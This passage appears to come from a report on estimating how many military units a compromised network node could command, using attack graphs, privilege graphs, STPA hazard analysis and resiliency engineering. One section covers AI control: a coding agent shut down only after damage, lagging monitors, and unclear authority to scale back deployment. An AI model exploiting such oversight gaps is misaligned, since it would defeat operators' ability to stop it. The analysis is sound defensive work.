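The attackers compromised 8% of the machines that MulVAL had marked as possible to compromise and 29% of those it had marked as impossible. The 80 machines it marked as possible included six of the 40 that the attackers compromised, while 80 machines chosen at random would have included about 16 on average.

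Two systematic errors explain the 34 misses. In all 34, the attackers used a flaw that Nexpose had not reported. One Windows flaw alone gave them 24 machines. When Sommestad and Sandström added the missing flaws by hand, MulVAL still missed 27 of the 34 because it treated flaws exploited over a network as giving an attacker an ordinary user's rights, although these gave full control. With both errors corrected, MulVAL predicted all 40 according to the paper's results section and 39 according to its conclusion.

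Counting any level of access as a compromise was an easier way to catch all 40. But MulVAL then also flagged the vast majority of the machines the attackers never took, so its predictions would have been of little use.

The 74 apparent false alarms are weaker evidence against the tool. Two teams failing to compromise a machine in two days doesn't prove that it is safe, and they rarely tried the reliable exploits on MulVAL's paths. The 34 misses are harder to excuse, because the attackers did what MulVAL had marked as impossible. One could object that the experiment really tested the scanner. Sommestad and Sandström reply that the designers of these tools promote them for use with scanner data, and cite earlier research in which scanners found only about half the flaws in a network. Their reply seems fair, at least for anyone who plans to rely on automated input.

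The three-to-one ratio could easily be different on another network, because so many misses came from one flaw and one bad rule. The test also involved a single tool and software that is now very old. But missing data made the tool understate how far an intruder could spread, and that finding carries over. If a scanner overlooked the flaw in C, the calculation would put P's direct command reach at 25% when P could get to 55%, and nothing in the output would warn the commander. The mistaken rule about user rights could cause the same error even if the scanner had found the flaw.

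### Adding probabilities

An ordinary attack graph treats a nearly impossible attack and an easy one alike. Probabilistic attack graphs give each step a probability of success and combine these probabilities. *Aggregating vulnerability metrics in enterprise networks using attack graphs* (Homer, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) shows why this takes care. Suppose an attacker must complete one step and then any one of five others, and each of the six has a 50% chance of working. The chance of reaching the goal is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5^5), or about 48%. An analyst who treats the five routes as independent, each with a 25% chance, gets 1 − 0.75^5, or about 76%. That is too high, because all five routes fail if the shared step fails.

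An attacker's skills create a similar link between steps. If an attacker with a 60% chance of exploiting a certain flaw succeeds on one machine, the same attack will almost certainly work on another machine with that flaw, so the chance of taking both is close to 60%, not 36% (0.6 × 0.6).

Whether attacks are linked can make a large difference to command reach. Suppose C and F run the same software, share a flaw that an intruder at P has a 60% chance of exploiting at each node, and both handle approvals internally. On average, P could task 10 + 0.6 × 12 + 0.6 × 8 = 22 units, whether or not the two attacks are linked. But the chance that P gains all 30 units is 36% if the attacks are independent and nearly 60% if they are linked. The average doesn't show this difference, so a commander also needs to know the chance of the worst case.

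The probabilities are mostly guesses, and Homer and colleagues describe them as "virtually impossible to obtain". When they tried the method on servers in a university department, one server with 67 flaws scored 0.99 and another with four scored 0.89. Most of the 67 were in a single web browser. Grouping flaws by application changed the scores to 0.98 and 0.73, which was closer to what experienced administrators expected. The model used an 80% chance that people would open the vulnerable programs, but they rarely did on those servers, so the department's administrator still didn't act on the scores.

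*Host Attack Graph for Botnet Propagation* (2026) uses similar probabilities for each host to simulate how an infection spreads through networks of 80 to 200 hosts. For a military network, analysts would also have to guess how skilled a foreign intelligence service is, because such services take care to hide their abilities.

### Flaws and links that nobody has recorded

NetSPA avoids guessing whether an attack would work by assuming the worst case, in which an attacker succeeds whenever they can reach a known flaw. This doesn't account for flaws that nobody has found, or those that defenders can't yet detect. *Demand-Driven Vulnerability Detection for Cloud Security Posture Management* (2026) draws attention to the delay between when a flaw is published and when a rule for detecting it arrives, a delay the attack-graph literature has largely ignored.

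An analyst could assume that some undiscovered flaws exist and see what changes. The table is based on the original set-up, with no known flaw in C, and on the same assumption as before that C and F handle approvals internally.

| Undiscovered flaws assumed | Units P could task | Direct command reach |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 25% |
| one, in F | 18 | 45% |
| one, in C | 22 | 55% |
| two, in C and F | 30 | 75% |

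The last row equals P's network reachability, because if every node that P can contact has a flaw, the attack graph adds nothing to a list of connections. The rows in between are more useful because they show that the discovery of one more flaw could more than double P's reach.

Attack graphs can also miss connections. Armed forces keep some data in classified enclaves, separate networks that only cleared people may enter. If analysts can't scan an enclave, they can't add its connections to the graph, and the algorithm treats those routes as if they didn't exist. NetSPA checks whether two hosts can communicate over TCP or UDP, the protocols that carry most internet traffic. A drone's radio control link that uses neither would not appear unless someone added it by hand, and nor would a memory stick carried between networks. Modellers can include other kinds of link if they know about them,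 as Pi and colleagues did with the internal networks of cars.

An attack graph, like a dependency map, would be valuable to an enemy. The NetSPA team therefore concluded that each site should generate its own graphs in a physically protected area, preferably on a computer with no network connection. A map of a whole force would have to combine data from many such sites.

### Gains that an intruder can lose

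Ammann and colleagues admit that some attacks break the monotonic assumption. For example, one attack repairs the flaw it used to get in, so nobody can use that flaw again, but the attacker is already inside and loses nothing that matters. In over a year of encoding exploits, their laboratory had found none that fit the assumption worse than this one. They left out the case in which defenders catch the intruder.

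The monotonicity assumption suits footholds better than tasking. An intruder tries to keep a foothold, but commanders routinely reassign units for reasons unrelated to the intruder. Suppose that at noon D hands 5 of its 10 drones to F to spot targets for the artillery, and that those drones then obey only F. P's direct command reach falls from 10 units to 5, or 12.5% of the force, but a monotonic list still includes all 10.

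The list can also combine gains that never exist at the same time. Say an administrator revokes P's credentials on D at noon, and a software update creates the flaw in C an hour later. P could task 10 drones in the morning and 12 aircraft in the afternoon. A monotonic analysis of the whole day gives 22 units, although P could never task more than 12 at once.

For tasking, the monotonic result is best read as an upper limit. If the drones switch to F whenever D goes silent, an intruder who controls the software on both nodes but has lost the right to issue orders from D could shut D down and command the drones from F. The algorithm doesn't allow preconditions such as "D is not running", so the analyst would have to enter "D is silent" as a separate gain, or the upper limit could be too low.

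Tracking every handover exactly would bring back the explosion in the number of states. If each of the 40 units could take orders from any one of three nodes, there would be 3^40 possible assignments, or about 12 billion billion. Rerunning the monotonic calculation after each handover would take less computation. Each run would start with whatever the intruder still had, including any copied password that still worked but excluding drones that now took orders from someone else. To work out that starting point, the analyst needs to know who holds which rights and when those rights expire, and a vulnerability scan reveals little of that.

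## Identity and privilege graphs

A privilege graph records which accounts and machines hold rights over which others, so it can supply some of what a vulnerability scan leaves out. The people who build these graphs also argue that stolen or excessive rights usually determine how far a compromise spreads, and that software flaws matter less. If they are correct, an army could patch every machine on its network and still leave P able to task more units than anyone intended.

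### Why rights might matter more than flaws

A patch for the flaw in C would stop an intruder who relied on that flaw, but not one who signed in to C with an officer's real password, because the software would be working normally. SpecterOps' *2025 State of Attack Path Management* (2025) gives examples of ordinary rights that can combine. A help-desk worker can reset passwords, an old group still has access to a file server, and an administrator has left a session open on a shared machine. Each looks harmless, but an intruder who links them may get from a junior account to one that controls the whole network.

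SpecterOps sells software that finds such chains, so it has a reason to stress them, but it can point to real cases. In 2024, a criminal broke into the accounts of several customers of Snowflake, a cloud data company, after malware on a contractor's computer collected their passwords. In May 2025, Microsoft reported that a Russia-affiliated group was hijacking live sessions as well as stealing passwords, and that its targets included governments and defence organisations. An attacker who hijacks a live session avoids the login checks because the real user has already passed them.

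*Navigating the Paths of Risk* (2023), from another security vendor, XM Cyber, attributes over 70% of the exposures it found to techniques that target credentials and permissions. That is a share of the weaknesses found, not of the damage they caused. Software flaws can also account for most of the machines attackers take. In the Swedish test of MulVAL, a single Windows flaw gave the attackers 24 of their 40 machines. Much of the software in that exercise was years out of date, so the claim about rights is probably most accurate for well-patched networks.

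### Heat-ray and identity snowball attacks

*Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) introduced the term "identity snowball attack" for an intrusion that grows by collecting users' access rights. When Alice logs in to a machine, it receives a digital ticket that lets it make requests in her name, so she doesn't have to retype her password. An intruder who controls the machine can use the ticket too. If Alice administers other machines, the intruder can take those over without exploiting a flaw in the login system, then wait for more people to log in.

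The three researchers, all at Microsoft, modelled the problem as a graph of machines, accounts and security groups. An arrow means that whoever controls the item at its start can also control the item at its end, or act with its rights. There are four kinds of arrow:

- from a machine to each account that has logged in on it
- from an account to each group it belongs to
- from an account to each machine it administers
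- from a group to each machine its members administer

A node's reach is everything that can be reached from it by following the arrows, over any number of steps. An ordinary list of permissions leaves out the login arrows, so it shows which machines Alice may use, but not that logging in to one of them exposes all the others she administers.

The researchers built the graph for one large organisation from 8.5 days of records in March 2007. It had 197,631 machines, 91,563 accounts and 62,725 groups, with about 4.5 million arrows between them. They picked 1,000 machines at random from those someone had logged in to during that period. From 981 of them, an intruder could reach more than 1,000 other machines.

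The records contain 130,796 different pairings of a machine with an account, so at least a third of the machines had no logins and could not have started a snowball that week. For confidentiality, Dunagan and colleagues didn't publish how far beyond 1,000 machines the reach went, and 1,000 is only about 0.5% of the organisation's machines. The study therefore shows that a large compromise could start almost anywhere people were working, but it doesn't give the share of the organisation that one machine could reach, which is the kind of figure that command reach requires.

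The graph also ignores when each login happened, on the assumption that people return to the same machines. To check whether an attack depended on this assumption, the researchers tried a version in which every ticket disappeared immediately after login and no login recurred. From the median of 100 starting machines, an intruder could still reach over 700 others within a day.

Heat-ray is a program that recommends repairs. It looks for a small set of arrows whose removal would split the graph into large separate pieces, and it learns from an administrator's choices which changes would stop people doing their jobs. After ten rounds and 1,745 accepted changes, a process that took less than three hours, only 41 of 1,000 sampled machines could reach more than 1,000 others. Simpler rules, which took rights away from large groups and limited powerful accounts to one machine each, still left more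 than 240 sampled machines with that reach.

These figures come from calculations on the graph, not from trial attacks. *Formal Proof of Security Algorithms Based on Reachability Reduction* later verified defences of this type using a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Such a proof can't establish whether the graph matches the real network.

### A credential left on L

Suppose that an administrator of F signs in to L to fix a fault and leaves a credential for F behind. If P has full administrative rights on L, an intruder who controls P can follow the arrows from P to L, from L to the administrator's account, and from that account to F. A scan for flaws would find nothing wrong with F. If F handles approvals internally, P could then task F's 8 batteries as well as D's 10 drones, which raises P's direct command reach from 10 units to 18, or 45% of the force.

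The graph can be used to count units only if it has the same "accepts orders from" arrows that a dependency map would need. Direct command reach is the share of the force's units that these arrows connect to the compromised node.

Logins can make this figure change several times a day. If the administrator works on L for two hours a day and the credential disappears afterwards, P's reach is 45% for those two hours and 25% for the other 22. The average of about 27% would give a commander false comfort, because an intruder who copied the credential could keep using it until it expired.

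### BloodHound

BloodHound, made by SpecterOps, builds graphs like Heat-ray's from Active Directory, the Microsoft service where many organisations list their accounts, groups and machines. It started in 2016 with three kinds of node and a few kinds of link. By 2025 it had over 30 kinds of node and over 130 kinds of link, many for narrow permissions such as the right to add members to a group.

Some attacks need two permissions together. BloodHound records each permission separately, and adds an arrow that a path can follow only when one account holds both. This approach would suit a drone that needs one permission to move and another to fire.

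A rule that two different officers must approve an order is harder to represent. An intruder who controlled both officers' accounts could satisfy it, but a search for paths would find nothing because neither account holds both permissions. The analyst would need the growing list of the intruder's gains that attack graph tools keep, because rules in those tools can require two gains together.

SpecterOps has also had to correct false alarms in BloodHound, which used to treat trust between two directories as a route an attacker could follow. Trust lets someone with an account in one directory prove their identity to machines in the other, but they still need permission to control anything there. Similarly, a battery's equipment might verify that a message came from P without accepting P's orders.

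Missing links cause the opposite error. When SpecterOps added links between in-house directories and the matching cloud accounts, some organisations whose graphs had shown no path to their top administrators turned out to have many. In a 2024 analysis, it found that every environment it examined was synchronising privileged roles, and 70% were synchronising the most powerful ones. Similarly, an army that joins two command networks might create routes that appear in neither network's graph.

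### Measurements in real organisations

Few published figures show how many accounts can reach the most privileged ones, and most of the related data comes from vendors with a commercial interest. According to XM Cyber's 2023 report, attackers can reach 70% of the critical assets on in-house networks in three steps. SpecterOps describes organisations where all ordinary users had administrative rights on every workstation, sometimes for years, without anyone noticing. It also reports that customers often reduced the exposure of their most privileged accounts by over 30% in the first 30 days. If so, much of that access was probably unnecessary.

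Many organisations don't keep such a graph up to date. SpecterOps' *2026 Trends in Identity Attack Path Management* (2026), a survey of more than 500 security and identity leaders, found that 39% of organisations continuously evaluate attack paths. For the rest, a figure for reach could be out of date by the time anyone used it.

Software accounts matter here because P has one. SpecterOps estimates that there are about 20 for every human account and expects that ratio to rise, since every AI agent needs an identity. SpecterOps' *Trends in Identity APM 2026* (2026) cites research by the security company Entro Labs, which found that 97% of these non-human accounts had excessive privileges. On Amazon's cloud service, over 5.5% of these accounts were full administrators. "Excessive" depends on a vendor's view of what each account needs, but full administrator status is easier to check. An AI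 agent may also act with rights delegated by a person, which a count of its own permissions could miss.

Armed forces use much of the same software as companies. Kohler (2022), in *Yes, Active Directory Attack Paths are THIS Bad for Everyone*, lists military agencies among the users of Active Directory. Military privilege graphs are presumably secret, so outsiders can't easily tell whether military directories are better managed than commercial ones.

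### The Army's 2025 memo on NGC2

An internal Army memo partly describes access rights on a military network. Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer, signed it on 5 September 2025. Chiulli was also the authorizing official for the NGC2 prototype.

Pomerleau, in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, broke the story for the trade publication Breaking Defense. Chiulli had found "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls, processes, and governance" and an apparent rush to add capabilities without real oversight. Stone (2025), in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*, which draws on a copy that Reuters saw, gives more of the detail:

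- **Access:** Any authorised user could open all applications and data, whatever their clearance or need. dev.ua's *US Army finds critical cyber threats in Anduril and Palantir's NGC2* explains that the prototype lacked role-based access control, which limits users to what their role requires.
- **Logging:** The system kept no logs of what users did, so someone could misuse classified information without leaving a record.
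- **Software:** The platform hosted other companies' applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code. Three more each had over 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment.

"We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," Chiulli wrote. Chiulli concluded that the Army had to treat the system as "very high risk" because an adversary was likely to gain lasting, undetectable access.

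Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, responded in a statement that streamlined procedures had helped the programme office and the vendor sort the vulnerabilities and reduce the risk (Collins, 2025, *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*). He told Reuters that many fixes took only days or weeks, and that he thought just one application still had vulnerabilities. According to dev.ua, Army officials said the measures allowed an exercise to go ahead on 15 September without delay.

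Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already addressed the concerns as part of normal development. A Palantir spokesperson said, "No vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform."

Palantir's reply concerns flaws in its own software and doesn't address the complaint that every user could open everything. Garciga's comment about the one remaining application also concerns flaws. None of these replies explains what access rules the Army or its vendors introduced.

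At the annual meeting of the Association of the United States Army that autumn, Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, the Army's senior officer for networks, discussed attribute-based access control, which decides each request using facts about the user and the data. GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2* reports that the Army was implementing it, but Rey still described it as a goal.

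By August 2026, Army officials were telling reporters that every application now went through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). In a recent test, monitoring tools had automatically quarantined an application that behaved unusually. These steps address the complaints about unassessed software and poor visibility more directly than the complaint about access.

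Soldiers can also now log in once. An earlier version made them repeatedly type long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. The change is sensible, but it makes the security controls behind the login more important, because anyone who took over a soldier's session might gain access to everything that session could reach.

### When every user can open everything

In a graph of the arrangement Chiulli described, almost every account would have an arrow to almost every application. If the invented force worked the same way, opening an application included the right to issue orders in it, and C and F handled approvals internally, a supply clerk's account could task the same 30 units as P or the commander's own account. Every account would then have a direct command reach of 75%, equal to P's network reachability.

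That figure would be a serious warning, but a commander could not use the graph to decide which account to protect first. Removing one right would usually change nothing, because other routes would remain. Counting routes wouldn't help either. Ten fully connected machines have 3,628,800 routes that visit all ten, yet each machine can reach only the other nine.

The 75% also assumes that a user who can open a fire-control application can give orders in it. Chiulli's complaint was about access to applications and data, which may not include permission to give orders. If the clerk could only read, the clerk's direct command reach would be zero. An analyst would need to know the permissions inside each application to choose between zero and 75%.

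Poor logging would also make the graph harder to build. Heat-ray built its login arrows from records of every ticket the login system granted. If the gap in NGC2's logs extended to logins, an analyst could list what each user was allowed to do but could not tell which machines held their live sessions.

### Orders that no directory lists

A directory controls access to computers and files, but many military orders don't depend on that access. A unit may accept an order because the sender has a certain role in an application, the message is in the right format, or a soldier recognises the voice on the radio. A graph built only from directory rights can therefore underestimate how much of the force some accounts could task and overestimate it for others.

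Suppose a captain has an ordinary account in the directory, but F's own software lists her as the officer in charge of fire missions. Her account can task 8 batteries, yet it would have no special importance in a graph of directory rights. A network administrator might control every server in the force and still be unable to move the 10 infantry companies, because they obey only voice orders.

A receiving system's own rules can matter more than a list of permissions. In July 2024, Microsoft disclosed a flaw in VMware's server software, which automatically gave full administrative control to any directory group with a particular name, no matter who had created the group. Someone reading the directory would have missed the danger unless they knew about this rule. Similarly, if a battery's equipment accepted any correctly formatted fire mission, every node that could transmit to it could task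 it, including nodes with no rights over F.

BloodHound Enterprise, the commercial version, could help with part of this. It lets customers mark the systems they consider critical and look for paths into them. An army could mark C, D and F and find every account with a route to one of them. Analysts would still have to ask each unit which orders it accepts and how it checks them, since the directory records neither.

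## Hazard analysis of unsafe commands

In systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), safety engineers draw a diagram of who commands what, then ask when each command could cause harm. Nancy Leveson, an aerospace engineer at MIT, developed the method for complex systems such as aircraft. According to *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020), she and William Young, a US Air Force officer, were the first to present a version for deliberate attacks, called STPA-Sec. An STPA diagram links each controller to whatever takes its commands, so it might supply the "accepts orders from" arrows that dependency maps and privilege graphs lack.

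### The case for starting with losses

Young and Leveson argue that security teams usually start in the wrong place, by listing possible attackers and the flaws they might use, then trying to close the gaps. The list of threats is long and keeps changing, and defenders know little about what attackers want or can do. A defence designed for the wrong attacker may not work, and a simple procedural mistake can let in an amateur whom nobody had considered.

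Young and Leveson would start with losses, meaning outcomes that the force cannot accept, such as shelling its own troops. A commander can name a handful of these, and engineers can then work out which commands could cause each one and limit those commands. Designers control these limits but not a foreign intelligence service. A good limit also works whatever caused the bad command, so it can stop insiders and attackers nobody foresaw.

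One of their examples is Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges. In their account, the control system had a false reading of the centrifuges' speed and ordered them to go faster when they were already at maximum speed. An independent speed limit would have blocked that order whether malware or a faulty sensor had caused the false reading.

The argument comes from safety engineering, where looking for broken parts often misses the causes of an accident. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) reports that few of the causes of the Texas City refinery explosion were random equipment failures, and that even those mostly came from poor maintenance procedures.

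Crown jewels analysis also starts with the mission, but analysts use it to identify the machines the mission cannot lose, while Young and Leveson look for commands that could do damage. They want analysts to study threats only after working out which commands matter. Their approach seems right for setting priorities, but it can't replace a vulnerability scan, because an analyst could list every harmful command C might send and still not know that C has a flaw P can use.

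### The four steps

Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, set out the procedure:

1. Name the losses and the hazards. A loss is anything the people involved cannot accept. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions. A release of radioactive material is a hazard because the wind might carry it to a city, and engineers can control the release but not the wind.
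2. Draw the control structure. Downward arrows are commands, or "control actions", and upward arrows are feedback. Each controller also has a process model, meaning its current picture of whatever it controls.
3. List the unsafe control actions, which are commands that would lead to a hazard in a particular context.
4. Find the scenarios behind each one. These explain why a controller might give an unsafe command, or why a safe command might not take effect.

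Security analysts follow the same steps and add deliberate causes in the last one.

A control action can be unsafe in four ways. The controller may fail to give a command when the system needs it, or give one when doing so causes harm. It may give the right command too early, too late or in the wrong order. If a command lasts for some time, the controller may also stop it too soon or keep it up too long. In a drone example from *A Systems Approach for Eliciting Mission-Centric Security Requirements* (2017), an operator holds a turn so long that the aircraft stalls.

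Leveson and Thomas describe these four categories as provably complete, but the finished list can still be incomplete, because analysts have to think of the contexts in which each command would be harmful.

### D's order to a drone

In the invented force, suppose D can order a drone to fly to a point and circle there until D releases it. The commander wants to avoid deaths among the force's own soldiers and the loss of drones. The analysts name three hazards: a company crosses ground that no drone is watching, a drone enters airspace that the batteries are firing through, and a drone stays out with too little fuel to return.

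| Kind of unsafe control action | Example for D's order | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Needed but not given | D sends no drone when a company sets out towards an unwatched wood | unwatched ground |
| Given when harmful | D sends a drone into the batteries' line of fire during a bombardment | drone among shells |
| Wrong time or order | D sends a replacement only after the first drone has left for home | unwatched ground |
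| Stopped too soon | D releases the drone before the company has crossed the wood | unwatched ground |
| Kept up too long | D keeps the drone circling after it should have turned back | too little fuel |

The last two rows are both examples of the fourth kind.

D might send a drone into the line of fire because F changed its firing plan and the update never reached D. An intruder might feed D a false plan, with the same effect. An intruder who controls P might also use P's credentials on D to send the order directly. In all three cases, the drone would be protected if it refused to enter any current firing zone, provided it got the zones from F by a route that didn't pass through D.

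The list covers both the loss of D and its misuse. Switching D off could cause the hazards in the first and last rows, since nobody would send the drone or call it home. An intruder who wants to send a drone into the line of fire or release it early needs D to keep running.

### Missile defence, a helicopter and drones

The US Missile Defense Agency used STPA to assess a system with some of the same problems as a common data layer. The agency was joining radars, ship-based sensors, command software and interceptors from separately developed programmes. *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment* (Pereira, Lee and Howard, 2006) explains the approach with a fictional interceptor and the hazard of an accidental launch.

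One of its commands, "fire enable", makes a launch station ready to accept orders to fire:

- If nobody sends the command, no missile can launch, which may lose the battle but doesn't cause this hazard.
- If someone sends it by mistake, one more error could launch a missile.
- Sending it too early creates the same opening, and sending it late only causes delay. If it arrives out of sequence with the "fire disable" command, the station could stay ready to fire when it shouldn't.
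- Stopping it too soon doesn't apply, because the command is a single message.

Pereira and colleagues then describe two ways the command could go out by mistake without any part failing. Operators could switch off every rule for retiring old radar tracks. If somebody then entered "weapons free" by accident, the software would enable firing with no threat in the sky. The other cause is a short delay before the software registers that a launch station has switched from simulators to live interceptors. During that delay, a command meant for a test could reach a live station.

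Although the agency also analysed the real system, Pereira and colleagues don't say how many hazards it found there. They report that the work gave managers a sound basis for deciding which risks to accept, but one of the three authors was the system's safety officer and the other two worked for the firm that helped with the analysis.

A comparison on the UH-60MU, a version of the Army's Black Hawk helicopter, provides better evidence. In *A New Approach to Hazard Analysis for Rotorcraft*, Abrecht, Arterburn and colleagues (2016) applied STPA to the cockpit warnings for the helicopter's electrical and flight control systems. They compared the results with a safety report that others had produced by traditional methods. STPA identified every hazard in the report for those two systems, and many more.

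The report covered a fault that could stop the auxiliary power unit from starting, which would leave the rotor blades without de-icing. The STPA team also considered a crew that acknowledges a generator warning before any ice forms, then forgets to switch on the backup power when it does. The report also rated loss of communication as a marginal hazard, although investigators had named it as an important cause when friendly fire destroyed a Black Hawk in 1994.

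Leveson was one of the researchers, and finding more causes doesn't prove that the extra ones are important. The team also says a one-to-one comparison was impossible because the two analyses had different levels of focus. The result is still evidence for STPA, because a method that only produced longer lists could easily have missed a cause listed in the earlier report.

The team also drew a control structure for combat operations that shows the organisations above the helicopter, which is the part of the work closest to command reach. But they analysed only the aircraft, because traditional methods leave organisations out and they wanted to compare the methods on the same system.

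*MISSION AWARE* (Bakirtzis, Carter and colleagues, 2017) combines STPA-Sec with threat data that Young and Leveson would leave until later. The test case was a drone on a reconnaissance mission. Commanders, operators and technical experts first agree on the outcomes they can't accept. Analysts then model the drone's parts, match them to known flaws and attack methods in public databases, and trace each match to the mission requirement it could violate. This can reduce the number of parts that need checking, although Bakirtzis and colleagues admit that in the worst case every part could affect the mission.

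Interest in the method has continued. Dayton Daily News' *AFIT hosts Cybersecurity and Safety Technical Interchange meeting* describes a two-day event on using STPA in US Air Force purchasing, where Young presented the security version. Kim's *Using a System-Theoretic Approach for Cyber Mission Assurance* (2023) studies a Canadian over-the-horizon radar. Most of these projects cover one aircraft, sensor or mission. The missile defence assessment comes closest to covering a whole force, but it was meant to prevent accidents, not to count what an intruder could command.

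### Stopping an AI agent too late

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied STPA to a published safety argument for controlling an AI agent and found that it could identify causes of hazards that less structured analysis might miss.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, modelled a coding agent inside a generic AI company. Their control structure has safety staff, a software engineer and the agent, with the company's code at the bottom. In one unsafe control action, the safety staff order the agent to be shut down only after it has done damage. This could happen even if each part worked as designed, because the staff might recognise the problem but have to wait for approval, or the warning might be stuck in a queue.

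Carlucci and colleagues also used a related method to look for gaps in AI companies' published safety frameworks. The frameworks gave a named controller the authority to expand an AI system's deployment, but named nobody with the authority to reduce it. They point out that a company may have such a person without mentioning them in its public documents. An army could check for the same gap by asking who may give P credentials on D and who may take them away.

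Delay would matter for P too. Among other controls, Carlucci and colleagues question monitoring that lags 30 minutes behind the agent. If the force took that long to notice false orders from P, a drone flying at 60 km/h could be 30 km away. P's direct command reach would stay at 25%, but a longer delay would let an intruder do more with it.

The upward arrows show who could notice that something is wrong. If the drones report their positions only to D, an intruder who controls D can send the staff false positions. If the drones also report to F, somebody there might see that they are in the wrong place.

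### Counting units from the control structure

Of the diagrams considered so far, only the control structure has links that stand for orders. An analyst can start at D, follow the downward arrows and count ten drones. Pereira and colleagues warn that a control structure is not a data-flow diagram, so it can't be produced by copying message names from technical documents. P sends data to C, F and D but can give orders only at D, so it could task the same ten drones.

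The *STPA Handbook* also has a rule for separating orders from influence. When a pilot declares an emergency, air traffic controllers have to respond, but the pilot has no authority over them. P's suggestions to the staff at C would likewise appear as a sideways arrow for "other information", not as a command.

However, the arrows show only the channels that designers meant to create, and an intruder may have others. If P's credentials on D were left over from an old test, an analyst working from design documents might draw no arrow between P and D and count zero units for P. A privilege graph would show those credentials.

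A first control structure also leaves out the equipment that carries an order. In Leveson and Thomas's example, a drone command passes through a button, a network switch, a radio transmitter and a satellite, none of which needs to appear at first. But if D's drones don't verify who sent an order, anyone who controls the transmitter could task all ten. Analysts would have to add such equipment before counting how many drones each node could task. A later variant, STPA-SafeSec, maps the abstract diagram to real components.

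An arrow also doesn't mean that the unit will obey. Leveson and Thomas say this explicitly, since pilots sometimes have good reasons to ignore an instruction. As with a privilege graph, analysts would still have to ask each unit which orders it accepts. Documents for military data links such as Link 16 could show which orders a system can send, but a system that can send an order may not have the authority to give it.

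Carlucci and colleagues expect that analysts working from the same sources would plausibly draw different control structures and list different hazards. They regard this as normal for such methods, which record each judgement so that others can challenge it. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way to write the scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to let reviewers find gaps.

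Leveson and Thomas play down mistakes about who controls whom, because the search for scenarios will usually find the same danger even if an analyst labels a command as feedback. That is reasonable for finding hazards but not for counting units. An analyst who treats P's flight plans as orders to C raises P's direct command reach from 10 units to 22, or 55% of the force, and no later step corrects the count. Two teams could draw the structure separately and compare their counts. If one got 10 and the other 22, they would know to ask the staff at C whether an aircraft can leave on P's plan alone.

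### Why the method gives no probabilities

STPA lists commands and scenarios without estimating how likely each one is. It is also a worst-case method, so Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to keep an unsafe control action on the list even if a safeguard should prevent the harm. The list would therefore include harmful orders from both C and D, although an officer has to approve C's orders and nobody checks D's. An analyst who wants to distinguish direct from indirect command reach would have to record that difference separately.

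The method's defenders reply that the missing probabilities don't exist. Abrecht and colleagues write that assigning probabilities to human decisions and software "makes no technical sense" and can distract from the most important dangers. They were writing about accidents, but deliberate attacks look even harder to predict, because an attacker can study the defences and attack the weakest point. Homer and colleagues had the same difficulty with attack graphs.

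Carlucci and colleagues make a narrower argument about losing control of an AI system. They say that there is no accepted way to break such an event into steps, no catastrophic case has happened, and tests of how AI systems tend to behave are still immature. They accept that ordinary cyber misuse is different, because analysts have a standard list of attack steps and decades of intelligence. The defenders' reply is therefore stronger for an agent that pursues its own aims than for an intruder who steals a password.

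A commander who can make only one repair still has to choose which one. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021), a thesis about US defence programmes, offers a compromise in which analysts rate how well each safeguard works and use that rating in place of a probability. Carlucci and colleagues decline to rank their hazards and leave that to people inside a company who can see its records of past incidents.

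Analysts could also rank the list by command reach, without estimating likelihoods. They would score each unsafe control action by the number of units that one compromised node could make carry it out. Sending drones into the line of fire would score ten for D and ten for P. A fault in one drone's own software that had the same effect would score one.

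## Resiliency metrics and limits on damage

Hazard analysts look for commands that could cause harm and put limits on them, while cyber resiliency engineers put limits on the whole network because they assume that an intruder will eventually get in. They want the system to continue its mission during an attack and to restrict the damage the attack can do. If the limits work, a commander may need only a reliable maximum for the number of units a compromised node could task, rather than an exact forecast.

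### Why engineers assume a compromise

The main US guide is *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues, 2021), which NIST staff wrote with three people from MITRE. It is about the "advanced persistent threat", a skilled intruder with the resources to keep trying. Even the best protection sometimes fails against such an intruder, so Ross and colleagues want organisations to defend systems "from the inside out". Dark Reading's *NIST Cyber Resiliency Framework Extended to Include Critical Infrastructure Controls* says the framework depends on the assumption that an attacker already has access or will gain it. The article calls the potential damage the "blast radius", which a resilient design contains.

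The argument is persuasive because forecasts of how far an intruder can spread have been badly wrong. MulVAL missed most of the machines that attackers took in the Swedish test, and in the invented force, overlooking a single flaw in C would hide more than half of P's direct command reach. If engineers could ensure that whoever controls P can never task more than five units, the worst case would be 12.5% of the force, whether or not anyone had found the flaw.

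Ross and colleagues give resilient systems four goals:

- **Anticipate:** prepare for attacks before they happen.
- **Withstand:** keep essential work going during an attack, if necessary in what NIST calls "a degraded or debilitated state".
- **Recover:** restore whatever the attack disrupted.
- **Adapt:** change the system as threats and conditions change.

All four concern keeping the mission going. Limiting an intruder's reach falls one level down, under the objective "constrain", which means limiting damage.

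### Four ways to limit reach

The guide lists 14 techniques, and four of them could directly affect how many units an intruder can task, or for how long.

Segmentation separates the parts of a system so that an intruder who takes one part doesn't automatically get the rest. The force could replace D with two machines that command five drones each and let P sign in to only one of them. P's direct command reach would fall from 25% to 12.5%. Adding a full copy of D would not help, since all ten drones would obey both machines. Redundancy is also on the guide's list, so two of its techniques can conflict. Ross and colleagues include a section on such conflicts.

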